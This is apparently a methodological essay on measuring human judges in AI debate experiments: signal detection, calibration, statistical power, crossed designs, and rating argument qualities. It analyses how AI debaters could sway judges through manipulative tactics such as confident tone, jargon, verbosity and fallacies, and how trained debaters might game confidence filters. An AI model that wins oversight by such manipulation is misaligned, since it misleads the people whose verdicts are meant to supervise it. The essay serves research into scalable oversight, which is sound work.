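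Judges were right in 84% of the debates between people. If they had no preference for either side, the same calculation gives a *d*′ of 1.41, unexpectedly close to the 1.43 for consultancy with people. On these figures, the opponent didn't make a false argument any easier to recognise. Debate was ten points more accurate because the judge could compare two arguments instead of assessing one, and because there was no single adviser to trust too much. This reading is tentative because the 88% is an estimate, and with only 96 consultancies the *d*′ of 1.43 could easily be off by 0.6 in either direction.

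When each judge decides only one debate, *d*′ and *c* can only describe the whole group. A group may appear unbiased because half of its judges favour the first speaker and half the second, and pooling their verdicts makes them look less sensitive than they are. To measure individuals, experimenters need many verdicts from each judge.

### Speaking order in the detective debates

Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They therefore chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right (*H*) and 59% of the time when that speaker was wrong (*F*). The difference is 4 points, *d*′ is about 0.07 and *c* is about −0.28, which means the judges preferred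 the first speaker and could hardly tell who was right.

Most of the judges (297) read a debate in which one side used a persuasive tactic, but the tactics don't explain the preference for the first speaker. The 72 judges who read unmanipulated debates were 75% accurate when the true side spoke first and 32% accurate when it spoke second. Those rates give a *d*′ of about 0.15 and a *c* of about −0.57, which is an even stronger preference.

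A more serious problem is that Liu's group used only four stories and kept the speaking order the same in every debate about a given story. The first speaker was right in two stories and wrong in the other two, so any difference between those pairs of stories would look like an effect of speaking order. The group writes that it could estimate the effect of order without confounding because position and truth were uncorrelated, but that does not rule out differences between the stories. The accuracies below are for the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

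| Story | Side that spoke first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | accusing the culprit | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | accusing the culprit | 66% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | accusing the innocent suspect | 51% |
| The Missing Briefcase | accusing the innocent suspect | 29% |

People may have believed the first speaker, or the two stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier. If order had no effect and the experimenters picked those two stories at random, they would have picked the two easiest one time in six, because there are six possible pairs. Liu's group report a p-value below 0.001 for the same pattern because their test treats the 369 verdicts as independent evidence about speaking order.

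Six language models also judged the four unmanipulated debates. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. This is weak evidence against the idea that the last two stories were harder, though models and people may find different stories difficult. Khan's human judges also showed little preference for the side that spoke first.

Running every debate in both orders, as Irving and colleagues suggested, would solve the problem by cancelling out the difficulty of the story. Carro and colleagues did this by swapping the arguments within each round, which gave them 200 debates on 100 pairs of statements.

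### Confidence as a measurement

A verdict records only which side the judge chose. If judges also state how confident they are, experimenters can tell a lucky guess from a firm conclusion. A judge is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are correct.

Good calibration is not enough, because a judge who reports 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated if half of the answers are right, but those reports don't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Judges may also exaggerate their confidence if they think confident answers earn more. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive by giving judges their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The table shows the expected scores for reporting different probabilities when a judge believes an answer is 70% likely to be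 right.

| Reported probability | Linear score | Logarithmic score | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −1.10 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.30 |

The linear score is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. A judge who is 70% confident in an answer can expect a higher linear score by claiming certainty. The logarithmic score, used in Michael's experiment, is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability stated for an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Under the logarithmic and Brier scores, the same judge does best on average by reporting 70%.

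People don't calculate these scores in their heads, so Michael's group showed judges a bar chart of the score they would get if either answer turned out to be correct. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, and the incentive was a place on a leaderboard. They were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when they were nearly certain, which is where the logarithmic rule penalizes errors most.

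In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues compared judges' Brier scores before and after an exchange. With debate, the score improved from 0.272 to 0.231. With consultancy, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, and judges were markedly overconfident at the upper end of the scale. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so both groups started slightly worse than that, and only the debate group ended up better. The researchers present this as a result about calibration, but the Brier score also improves when judges are right more often. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always claims 90% confidence scores 0.25, the same as someone who always answers 50%.

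Khan's group calculated a Brier score for each of their 21 judges. Accuracy and Brier scores varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy, mainly because judges differed widely in how they coped with dishonest consultants. If a system were trained on only a few people's verdicts from consultancy, the result would therefore depend heavily on who those people were.

Carro's group asked for confidence on a scale from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100. A pure guess between two statements has a 50% chance of being right, so these numbers aren't quite probabilities, but changes in them are still informative. With debate, average confidence rose from 58.2 to 67.9, and accuracy rose too. With consultancy, where a single adviser argues without an opponent, confidence rose more, from 57.4 to 73.4, while accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

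### Keeping only the confident verdicts

If confident judges are right more often, an AI developer could train on their verdicts and discard the rest. Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the verdicts above some confidence threshold, and coverage is the share of all verdicts above it. Carro and colleagues calculated both for people who had just read a debate.

Accuracy was 61.3% over all verdicts, 74.0% for those with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with a confidence of at least 85. This last group made up 27.6% of the verdicts, and the rest were right only about 56% of the time. Most of the useful information was therefore in the verdicts with a confidence of at least 85. There were about 60 of these, so the 75.0% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

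The filter would have failed in Liu's experiment, where 107 judges rated their confidence at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale and fewer than half of them were right. The tasks, scales and debates all differed, so it is hard to say why confidence predicted accuracy in one experiment and not in the other. A developer would have to check whether it does for each new kind of question.

Training debaters could also ruin a filter that counts only confident verdicts, even if the filter works at first. Under such a filter, a debater gains by making judges confident when it is winning and doubtful when it is losing. Carro's consultancy results show that confidence can rise a lot without any gain in accuracy. Researchers would need to measure selective accuracy again with the trained debaters.

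### How well judges know when they are right

Selective accuracy depends on the threshold and on how freely a judge uses high numbers. Signal detection theory offers a measure that doesn't, called meta-*d*′. Whereas *d*′ measures how well verdicts separate true answers from false ones, meta-*d*′ measures how well confidence separates the judge's own correct verdicts from their mistakes. It is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the judge's pattern of confidence ratings. Because both are on the same scale, researchers can divide one by the other:

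M-ratio = meta-*d*′/*d*′

A ratio of 1 means the judge's confidence reflects all the information that went into the verdict. A ratio near 0 means the judge is just as confident when wrong as when right. The ratio does not measure calibration. A judge who says 90% whenever they are right and 80% whenever they are wrong knows exactly which verdicts to trust, but is badly overconfident about the wrong ones. Feedback might teach this judge to lower their numbers. If a judge's confidence is the same for right and wrong verdicts, adjusting the numbers would not help distinguish them.

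Researchers need many ratings from each judge to estimate meta-*d*′, but a debate normally yields only one. One proposal is to treat every claim within a debate as a small trial. The judge rates how truthful each claim is and how confident they are in that rating, then picks the overall winner. A debate with twenty claims would produce twenty ratings, and researchers could see which claims had misled the judge.

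This would need a ground truth for every claim, which takes far more work to establish than one for every question. Claims in the same debate also depend on each other, so twenty ratings from one debate provide less evidence than twenty separate debates. And since verified quotations can mislead, a judge could rate every one of them correctly and still believe the wrong side. The overall verdict therefore has to remain the main measure, and claim-by-claim ratings can help explain it. The M-ratio also becomes meaningless when *d*′ is close to zero, as it was in Liu's experiment, because *d*′ is its denominator.

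### Judges and questions are both samples

An experiment's conclusions are supposed to apply to judges and questions beyond the ones it used. Researchers usually remember to recruit more judges, but adding questions is just as important, because a thousand people judging the same debate can only show how convincing that debate is.

Liu's experiment is a good example. If all 369 verdicts were independent, the average accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. But accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the four stories. If the stories are a sample of the detective stories that Liu's group could have used, the standard error is almost 10 points. The usual formula for the effective number of independent verdicts is

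*N*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *N* is the total number of verdicts, *m* is the number per story and ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between stories. Here *m* is about 92 and ρ about 0.13, which gives roughly 30. For predicting how people would do on a new story, the 369 judges are worth about as much as 30 judges who each read a different one.

Liu's main question was whether persuasive tactics shift verdicts. The study compared versions of the same story, so the story's difficulty cancels out, though the result may not hold beyond these four stories. Speaking order, however, never varied within a story, so its effect can't be separated from the story's difficulty.

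The experiments by Khan's and Michael's groups have the opposite weakness, with about 20 judges each and far more questions than Liu's four. A suitable analysis allows for both kinds of variation at once:

log-odds of a correct verdict = baseline + effect of the condition + judge *i* + question *j*

The judge term is how much better or worse judge *i* is than average, and the question term is how much easier or harder question *j* is. If a few gullible judges or easy questions produce a result, the estimated effect of the condition becomes more uncertain.

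Some of Carro's judges discussed the debate in groups before giving a final answer, so their answers were not independent. To test whether accuracy had changed, the researchers added up the change for each discussion room and counted each room, rather than each person, as one observation.

### How many verdicts are enough

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With that power, an experiment needs about 260 independent verdicts in each condition to detect a difference between 84% and 74% accuracy, and about 1,100 to detect a difference between 80% and 75%. Michael's group had 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people, so it had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points. Small experiments that do find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it,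 because only a large observed difference can reach significance.

Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 people, and analysed data from 507. The calculation assumed a medium-sized effect and applied only to the test of whether the procedure's effect depends on people's prior beliefs. It doesn't guarantee enough power for other comparisons, such as one between the 92 people who read a debate and the 80 who questioned a consultant.

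Researchers can also find effects that aren't there by running many tests. If they run 20 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the effects exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Liu's and Carro's groups applied Holm's correction to their main families of tests, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by that number minus one, and so on.

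Corrections for multiple tests only work if readers know how many tests the researchers ran. With preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, so they can't quietly pick whichever analysis comes out best. Liu's group preregistered their experiment and listed what they later changed. Their plan excluded people who failed a comprehension or attention check, but didn't specify the checks. They removed 31 of 400 participants, 29 of them for reading faster than 400 words a minute, a limit that wasn't in the plan. They also halved the bonus for a correct verdict to $0.50 and dropped a planned comparison between human and model judges. None of these changes looks suspicious, and readers can check them against the public plan.

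The effect of speaking order was not one of their hypotheses, so it is an exploratory result that suggests what to test next. The p-value is so small that the effect would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests, but no correction can make up for having only four stories.

### Significant in one condition but not in another

To show that two conditions differ, one has to test the difference itself. Finding a significant effect in one condition but not the other isn't enough, because the two effects may be almost the same size and fall on either side of the significance threshold.

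Michael's group claims that skilful debaters improve debate and make consultancy worse, partly because debate's advantage over consultancy was significant with human debaters but not with GPT-4. The advantage was 10 points with people and −2 points with GPT-4. If the sessions were independent, the 12-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points and a p-value of about 0.15. The data fit the claim, but they would also be unsurprising if the debaters' skill made no difference.

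Carro and colleagues state that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, citing a significant rise with debate (*p* = 0.028) and no significant change with consultancy (*p* = 1.0). Calculated roughly from their published rates, the two changes differ by 19 points, with a standard error of about 9. That gives a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests, so there is some direct evidence that debate helped more. But the debate group started ten points lower, at 41.3%, and had more room to improve. The final accuracies, 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, differ by only 9 points, with a p-value of about 0.24. An experiment would need about 500 judges in each condition to detect a difference of that size reliably.

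## Separating manipulation from sound persuasion

Suppose a judge starts a debate undecided and finishes it 80% sure that the first debater is right. The debater may have quoted the decisive paragraph, or may just have written at length in a confident tone. The judge's change of mind looks the same in both cases, and in training the debater would earn the same reward. The judge's accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because a confident tone also leads to correct verdicts when the honest side uses it.

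Observing which arguments persuade people also isn't enough to separate manipulation from sound persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that, in online discussions, the length of a reply was the strongest positive predictor of whether it persuaded its reader. But a longer reply may contain more evidence or only seem more thorough. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that the models' messages were longer, more complex and less hedged than people's, so they too could have persuaded readers by their content or by how they seemed.

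### Moving a tactic from one side to the other

Persuasive manipulation is influence through features of presentation that help a false answer as easily as a true one. Experimenters can test for it with a crossed design, in which they hold the evidence fixed and give a tactic to the true side in half the debates and to the false side in the other half. The web page of Liu's project, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, describes this as moving an advantage from one side to the other and checking whether the winner changes.

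The numbers in this example are invented. Each cell shows the share of judges who choose side A.

| | Side A uses the tactic | Side B uses the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Side A is right | 80% | 60% |
| Side B is right | 50% | 30% |

Averaged across each row, judges choose side A 70% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong, so being right raises its share by 30 percentage points. Averaged down each column, they choose it 65% of the time when it uses the tactic and 45% when its opponent does, a difference of 20 points. Judges would have been 75% accurate if the experimenters had given the tactic only to the true side, and 55% accurate if they had given it only to the false side. From the first result alone, the experimenters might have concluded that the tactic helps judges find the truth.

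A tactic may also help one side more than the other. To test this, experimenters need some debates in which neither side uses it. Suppose judges are right 65% of the time in those debates, and three tactics change their accuracy as follows (these numbers are invented too).

| Tactic | True side uses it | False side uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 75% | 55% |
| Longer quotations | 75% | 65% |
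| Irrelevant detail | 65% | 55% |

A confident tone gives either side ten points, so it is manipulation in the sense defined above. Longer quotations help only the side the text supports. Irrelevant detail is worse for truth-tracking than a tactic that helps both sides, because it helps only the side that benefits from confusion. The two columns differ by 10 points for both quotations and irrelevant detail, so the comparison with 65% is needed to tell that quotations are the most useful of these tactics and irrelevant detail the most harmful.

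Psychologists have used crossed designs to study how irrelevant neuroscience affects the way people judge explanations. In the original experiments, Weisberg and colleagues had people rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations included a remark about the brain that explained nothing. According to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, the remark made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts but had no effect on good ones.

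*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) later reported different results. In one experiment, 887 students each rated one version of a single explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good version from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely raised that of the bad version, from −0.04 to 0.07. In the paper's online experiment, with 430 people and 18 findings, neuroscience mostly impressed people with less expertise, and it did not help bad explanations significantly more than good ones. A tactic's effect can evidently depend on the audience and the material, so an experimenter can't assume a result from one set of debates will hold in another.

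It is hard to change how an argument is presented while holding its evidence fixed. In their online experiment, Väth's group put the neuroscience in a separate sentence so that the wording of the explanation stayed the same. Changing the tone of a whole text is more likely to change its content too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark the factual errors. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims that could be wrong, so the researchers had to check a sample of answers themselves to distinguish changes in the answers from changes in how people read them. By their count, cautious answers contained fewer errors than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers marked more errors in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers also overlooked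 more errors than usual in assertive answers.

### Four tactics in the detective debates

Liu and colleagues used a crossed design in their debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one language model argued both sides, describing the case, accusing a suspect and then writing a rebuttal for each. The judges never saw the story. For the false accusation, the researchers picked the innocent suspect with the highest net vote (guilty minus innocent) from readers of the story.

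Each story had one debate without any tactic. In the remaining 64 of 68 debates, one side used one of four tactics. For these, the researchers regenerated that side's argument and rebuttal and left the opponent's text unchanged. The table shows how far each tactic shifted verdicts towards the side that used it, in percentage points.

| Tactic | What the debater does | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
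| Anchoring | Keeps measuring everything against one fact from the opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Reasons badly, for example by distorting the opponent's claim | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Adds a second reason with its supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a tactic and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did, a difference of 17.2 percentage points. Liu's group report half of this difference, 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), as the average shift towards the side using the tactic.

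None of the four tactics had a significant effect when tested alone. This is little evidence about any of them, because each was tested on only 72 to 76 judges. An experiment would need about 250 judges per tactic to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 8.6 points. The four estimates are close enough that the tactics may all be equally effective, but the overall result doesn't prove that each one works.

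The published counts also allow a rough comparison of tactics used by the true side and the false side, assuming each side used them about equally often, as the researchers planned. Judges were right 51% of the time when nobody used a tactic, about 60% when the true side used one, and about 43% when the false side did. The tactics therefore helped true and false accusations by almost the same amount, as the definition of persuasive manipulation requires. Overall accuracy in the manipulated debates was 52%, so the tactics would have seemed to make no difference if the experiment had measured only accuracy.

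In those debates, judges chose the side with the tactic 17 points more often than the side without it, but chose the true side only about 3 points more often than the false one. The debates covered only four stories, so the weak influence of the truth may reflect those particular cases.

In the debates without a tactic, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, about 4 points more than when the first speaker used a tactic. The tactics therefore appeared to help only second speakers, but they could easily have helped first speakers too, because only 72 judges read the debates without a tactic and the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. The researchers' statistical model, which assumes that a tactic helps both speakers equally, put the first speaker's share in the debates without a tactic at 61.0%.

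### Whether these tactics compromise debate

Liu and colleagues conclude in their title that cognitive biases compromise AI debate. Their experiment shows that how a side argues can shift people's verdicts, but it is less clear that this compromises debate.

Before showing the debates to people, the researchers tested them on six language models. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and they regenerated the others until they passed. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from tactics that had already worked on a model, and a typical use of jargon would probably shift verdicts less. I still don't think we should dismiss the result.

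 Training would select successful tactics far more strictly than this filter did.

Liu's group also told the model which tactics to use, so the experiment can't show whether a debater would discover those tactics, or better ones, through training. Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence that it could, because their critics learned to write longer and longer critiques, but their judge was a model rather than a human.

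Verbosity is a doubtful example of manipulation, because the longer argument contained a second reason, and a judge should give some weight to an additional reason. A cleaner test would make the same points in more words. The overall result doesn't depend on verbosity alone, however, since the other three shifts average 7.8 points.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the tactic. Keeping the opponent's text unchanged makes the comparison clean but removes the protection debate is supposed to offer. Debaters couldn't object when the other side distorted their claims, and nobody told the judge when an impressive legal term added nothing. Researchers could rerun the debates with an opponent who is free to reply to the tactic and measure how much of the 8.6 points remains.

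Liu's group also never gave a tactic to both sides. When a model trains by debating itself, both debaters are likely to learn whatever tactics win. Those tactics might then cancel out or distract judges from the evidence altogether. The group also didn't test a single adviser using the same tactics. If an unopposed adviser could shift verdicts by 20 points with jargon, debate would still be the safer choice.

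### Asking judges what they noticed

The simplest way to test whether presentation influenced judges is to ask them. Liu's group did this after the verdict so that the question wouldn't put judges on their guard. Of the 297 judges who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported noticing biased argument, compared with 49% of those whose debate contained no tactic. This corresponds to a signal-detection *d*′ of about 0.17, so a judge's report of bias is almost no help in telling whether a tactic was present.

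Only 88 of the 297 judges (30%) identified the side that had used the tactic, and 33 (11%) identified the tactic itself. Those 88 judges chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. Spotting the tactic may have helped them resist it. But judges were asked about it after giving their verdict, so those who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

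Hosking and colleagues found a similar problem when crowdworkers rated specific faults in AI answers. Some answers responded to a different request from the one shown. Crowdworkers correctly rated these as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge factual accuracy separately. The researchers suspect that people first form a general impression, which then influences every rating.

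Noticing a tactic may help judges resist it, but it didn't make them more accurate. Those who identified the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. This is because the design was crossed, so the tactics supported true and false accusations equally often. A judge who distrusts a side because of its style will therefore reject some true accusations as well as some false ones. Judges who said they were familiar with a tactic were no less likely to follow it.

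### What research on lie detection suggests

People are poor at telling from someone's manner whether they are lying, so a judge may not be able to recognise a dishonest AI debater that way. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

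The average *d*′ in the lie-detection studies was 0.24, compared with about 1.4 for judges who questioned human consultants in the experiment by Michael's group. One of many differences between the tasks is that Michael's judges could ask for quotations from the story, while the lie-detection judges had only a brief encounter with a stranger.

Judges were worst at telling lies from truth when they could only watch the speaker. They were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, compared with 53.0% with sound alone and 54.0% with both. In direct comparisons, people also did better with a written transcript than with silent video. Bond and DePaulo think video encourages people to rely on a stereotype of the tormented liar. Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. An honest speaker who is afraid of not being believed can also look nervous.

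*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compares two possible reasons for this poor performance. People may look for the wrong signs, or there may be hardly any reliable signs to find. Training debate judges could correct the first problem but not the second. Of 158 behavioural signs that researchers have examined, most had no connection with lying, and the rest generally had only a weak one. This suggests that training judges to read people's behaviour better wouldn't help much.

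Judges cannot see an AI debater's face, but its text can still sound competent or incompetent. Hartwig and Bond found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with being deceptive (a correlation of 0.59). If the same is true of written debates, a fluent model will seem honest whichever side it argues, and a judge would do better to check its evidence than to go by how it sounds.

### Reading judges' explanations

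Researchers may be able to learn what judges relied on from their written explanations, without asking them to diagnose bias. Two of Liu's researchers sorted 242 explanations by the main kind of reasoning in each. They agreed on 80% of the explanations before discussing their differences. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% (86 of 186) for everyone else.

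Judges cited physical evidence almost entirely in two of the four stories, which were also the two where judges did best overall. The results within those two stories conflict, so they don't show that telling judges to look for physical evidence would make them more accurate.

| Story | Right when citing physical evidence | Right when citing something else |
|---|---|---|
| The Diamond Necklace | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
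| Our Quarterback Is Missing | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |

In the necklace story, the decisive clue happens to be physical, namely the marks that the culprit's pointed heels left in the bedroom carpet. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. The 77% therefore shows mainly that judges do well when they rely on the right clue for the case, and they can't know in advance which clue that is.

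Paying attention to physical evidence didn't protect judges from the tactics either. In manipulated debates, 69% of those who cited physical evidence chose the manipulated side, compared with 62% of everyone who gave an explanation. Judges who pointed out inconsistencies chose that side in only 2 of 8 cases, but eight cases are too few to support a conclusion.

A judge's explanation can also leave out what changed their mind. In a debate about a necklace, one judge sided with a debater who used verbosity to accuse an innocent colonel. The judge explained that the large pockets of the colonel's baggy suit gave him a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet suggested for the culprit. The explanation alone doesn't show whether the pockets convinced the judge or the longer case made them seem more important. The researchers also list the pockets as the additional reason for accusing the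 colonel, so the judge may have responded to an extra argument rather than to extra words.

### Rewriting arguments in a neutral style

Experimenters can try to remove the effect of presentation by rewriting both sides' arguments in the same plain style and showing them to new judges to see whether the verdict changes. The winning side's advantage should remain if it came from evidence but not if it came from jargon.

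Rewriting debaters' arguments in plain English works better against some tactics than others. A distorted version of an opponent's claim is still distorted after the rewrite, and correcting it would mean changing the argument. Style can also carry information. If a debater writes that a suspect was "probably" in the room, removing "probably" makes the claim more assertive and less accurate.

A language model can rewrite hundreds of debates cheaply, but it may change their meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. Heavy use of a language model raised the share of essays that took no side by 68.9% compared with essays written without one. The study also found that models shifted a collection of essays about self-driving cars towards supporting the cars. A model used to remove a tactic from a debate could therefore also weaken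 the stronger case or favour the answer it is biased towards, and either change would look like the effect of removing the tactic.

Experimenters can test whether the rewriting itself changes verdicts by also rewriting debates that contain no manipulative tactics and checking whether those verdicts change. People who don't know the correct answer can also compare the original and rewritten versions claim by claim and mark any claim that was removed or strengthened.

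### Asking for a second verdict

Experimenters could show judges the full story after the debate and ask for a second verdict. Judges who were persuaded by good evidence should usually give the same verdict again, while those persuaded by jargon have less reason to.

Some judges in Liu's experiment would probably have changed their minds if they had read the full story. The stories came from a website where readers vote on whether each suspect is guilty. In the story about a stolen school trophy, 88% of votes on the culprit were for guilty, compared with 25% of votes on the innocent suspect. Among the debate judges who explained their verdicts, only 51% chose the culprit. The difference suggests that the debates failed to convey much of what the story contained, although the website's readers may be unusually good at mysteries.

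However, counting changed verdicts misses cases where jargon persuades a judge of the correct answer, because the full text will confirm the verdict and the judge won't change it. A crossed design helps here too, by letting experimenters compare how many judges abandon the false side after reading the story when that side used jargon and when it did not. The extra reversals measure how many judges the jargon misled. The true number may be higher, because some misled judges will still defend their first verdict out of pride.

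Asking judges for their verdict again after a week, without new evidence, would test whether a debate's effect lasts. But judges forget evidence as well as style, so a judge who changes their verdict wasn't necessarily manipulated. In training, the debater would still earn its reward for the first verdict, even if its tactic worked for only ten minutes.

Reading the full text doesn't always settle a question. In the necklace story, readers voted guilty 58% of the time on the culprit and 55% of the time on the innocent colonel. Showing debate judges the story would leave many of them undecided or wrong. The experimenters would have to show them the author's solution instead, but then the second verdict would measure only whether they had read that solution.

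## Rating the qualities of an argument separately

If experimenters ask a judge only who won, the answer combines everything that influenced the judge, such as a decisive quotation or a confident tone. They could instead ask the judge to rate several qualities of each side's case separately, for example on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Question for the judge |
|---|---|
| Factual support | How good is the evidence for this side's factual claims? |
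| Validity | If those claims are true, does the conclusion follow? |
| Relevance | Do the claims bear on the question? |
| Response | How well does this side answer the strongest objection? |
| Clarity | How easy is the case to follow? |
| Persuasiveness | How convincing is the case as a whole? |

Researchers can then look for verdicts that don't fit the ratings of the reasons. Across many debates, they can estimate

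log-odds of choosing side A = *b*₀ + *b*₁Δ*S* + *b*₂Δ*V* + *b*₃Δ*P*

where Δ*S*, Δ*V* and Δ*P* are side A's ratings for support, validity and persuasiveness minus side B's. If *b*₃ is above zero, judges tend to choose the more persuasive side even when the two sides' support and validity ratings are equal. Something other than reasons is then probably moving them.

*b*₃ can also be positive when persuasiveness doesn't influence verdicts. A judge who has just chosen side A will naturally rate A's case as more persuasive, so the persuasiveness ratings should come from people who don't give a verdict. Noisy ratings can also make *b*₃ positive. Suppose that only the strength of the evidence influences verdicts, and that half of the variation in each rating, support and persuasiveness, comes from the evidence and half from random error. In a simple linear version of the model, the two ratings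 then get equal weight. If nine people rate support independently and the researchers average their ratings, the weight on persuasiveness falls to a ninth of the weight on support.

Clarity also complicates the analysis, because a judge who understands a case better may be right to find it more convincing. The analysis is an easy way to find suspicious verdicts, but a crossed design gives better evidence of manipulation.

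### What Irving and Askell asked their judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* doesn't propose separate ratings for an argument's qualities. The closest it comes is a remark that experimenters can tell judges to penalise debaters who depart from a set format. Irving and Askell also print the form they gave to judges of a trial debate about quantum computing. Its questions cover who is telling the truth, how confident the judge was before and after reading, and how useful the judge found another judge's questions to the debaters, but not the quality of the arguments.

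One of their general points does support the idea. They suspect that people answer less accurately when asked directly whether they prefer A or B than when asked about the reasons for their preference. But AISI doesn't mention separate ratings in its list of open problems about human judges either. Liu and colleagues do suggest having judges assess evidentiary support, logical validity and responses to counterarguments before giving a verdict, though they add that researchers still need to test this.

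### Defining the qualities

According to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), researchers who study argument quality most often use a scheme that Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017, which divides quality into three parts.

| Quality | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cogency | The premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion |
| Effectiveness | The argument persuades its audience, for example through clarity or emotional appeal |
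| Reasonableness | The argument helps to settle the issue, which includes dealing with the other side |

Cogency is too broad a measure for debate experiments because it combines factual support, relevance and validity. If experimenters ask only about cogency, they can't tell which of these lowered the rating. A judge who hasn't read the story can often see that a conclusion doesn't follow from a quotation, but can't tell whether the debater left out the next sentence. A cogent argument can also have a false conclusion, since a premise may be acceptable to a careful reader and still be wrong.

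Unlike the other two qualities, effectiveness, or how persuasive an argument is, is something experimenters want to measure without counting it in the argument's favour. A single question about overall quality does count it. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) describes a study in which crowdworkers chose which of two arguments they would recommend to a friend for a speech. On 100 arguments, these choices correlated more strongly with effectiveness than with either of Wachsmuth's other two qualities. The question also produced little agreement, with a kappa of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

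The full scheme has 15 ratings, which is a lot to ask of someone who has just read a debate. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) reduced it to four, one for each main quality and one for overall quality, and turned the finer distinctions into guiding questions. It used a five-point scale with an additional "cannot judge" option. Debate experiments should include that option too, since it is often the right answer when the evidence is in a text the judge hasn't seen.

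### Limiting the halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression influence ratings of specific qualities. Hosking's crowdworkers probably showed it when they reported extra factual errors in answers that were merely off topic. If a judge rates the side they like highly on every quality, six ratings contain little more information than one.

Researchers can estimate the halo effect by comparing correlations within and between judges. Suppose a judge's support ratings correlate at 0.7 with the same judge's clarity ratings, but at only 0.3 with another judge's clarity ratings. Well-supported cases may be clearer, which would explain the 0.3. The rest of the correlation comes from something specific to the judge, and the halo effect is the most likely explanation.

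The surest remedy is to have each judge rate only one quality. This takes six times as many people, and researchers can no longer tell which quality influenced a particular judge. As a compromise, one group could give verdicts while other groups each rate a single quality. Those ratings would also suit the equation above, because the raters would have no verdict to justify.

Experimenters can also hide information that may create the general impression, such as the speaker's identity. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, played recordings of debates to three groups of five listeners. Listeners who didn't know that an AI was taking part reported a change of mind 62% of the time, compared with about 34% in the two groups that knew. With only five people in each group, the difference could easily have another cause, but neutral labels such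 as "speaker 1" are easy to use.

People can rate the clarity of a passage or the evidence for a factual claim without knowing which side it supports, but they can't judge validity without seeing the conclusion. For validity ratings, experimenters could hide the topic by replacing loaded terms with neutral ones, so that an argument about gun control becomes one about "policy X", provided the argument still makes sense.

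Judges who rate an argument's qualities after giving their verdict may adjust the ratings to justify it. If judges rate the qualities first, doing so may change their verdict, so the experiment also needs a group that gives only a verdict.

### Whole speeches or single claims

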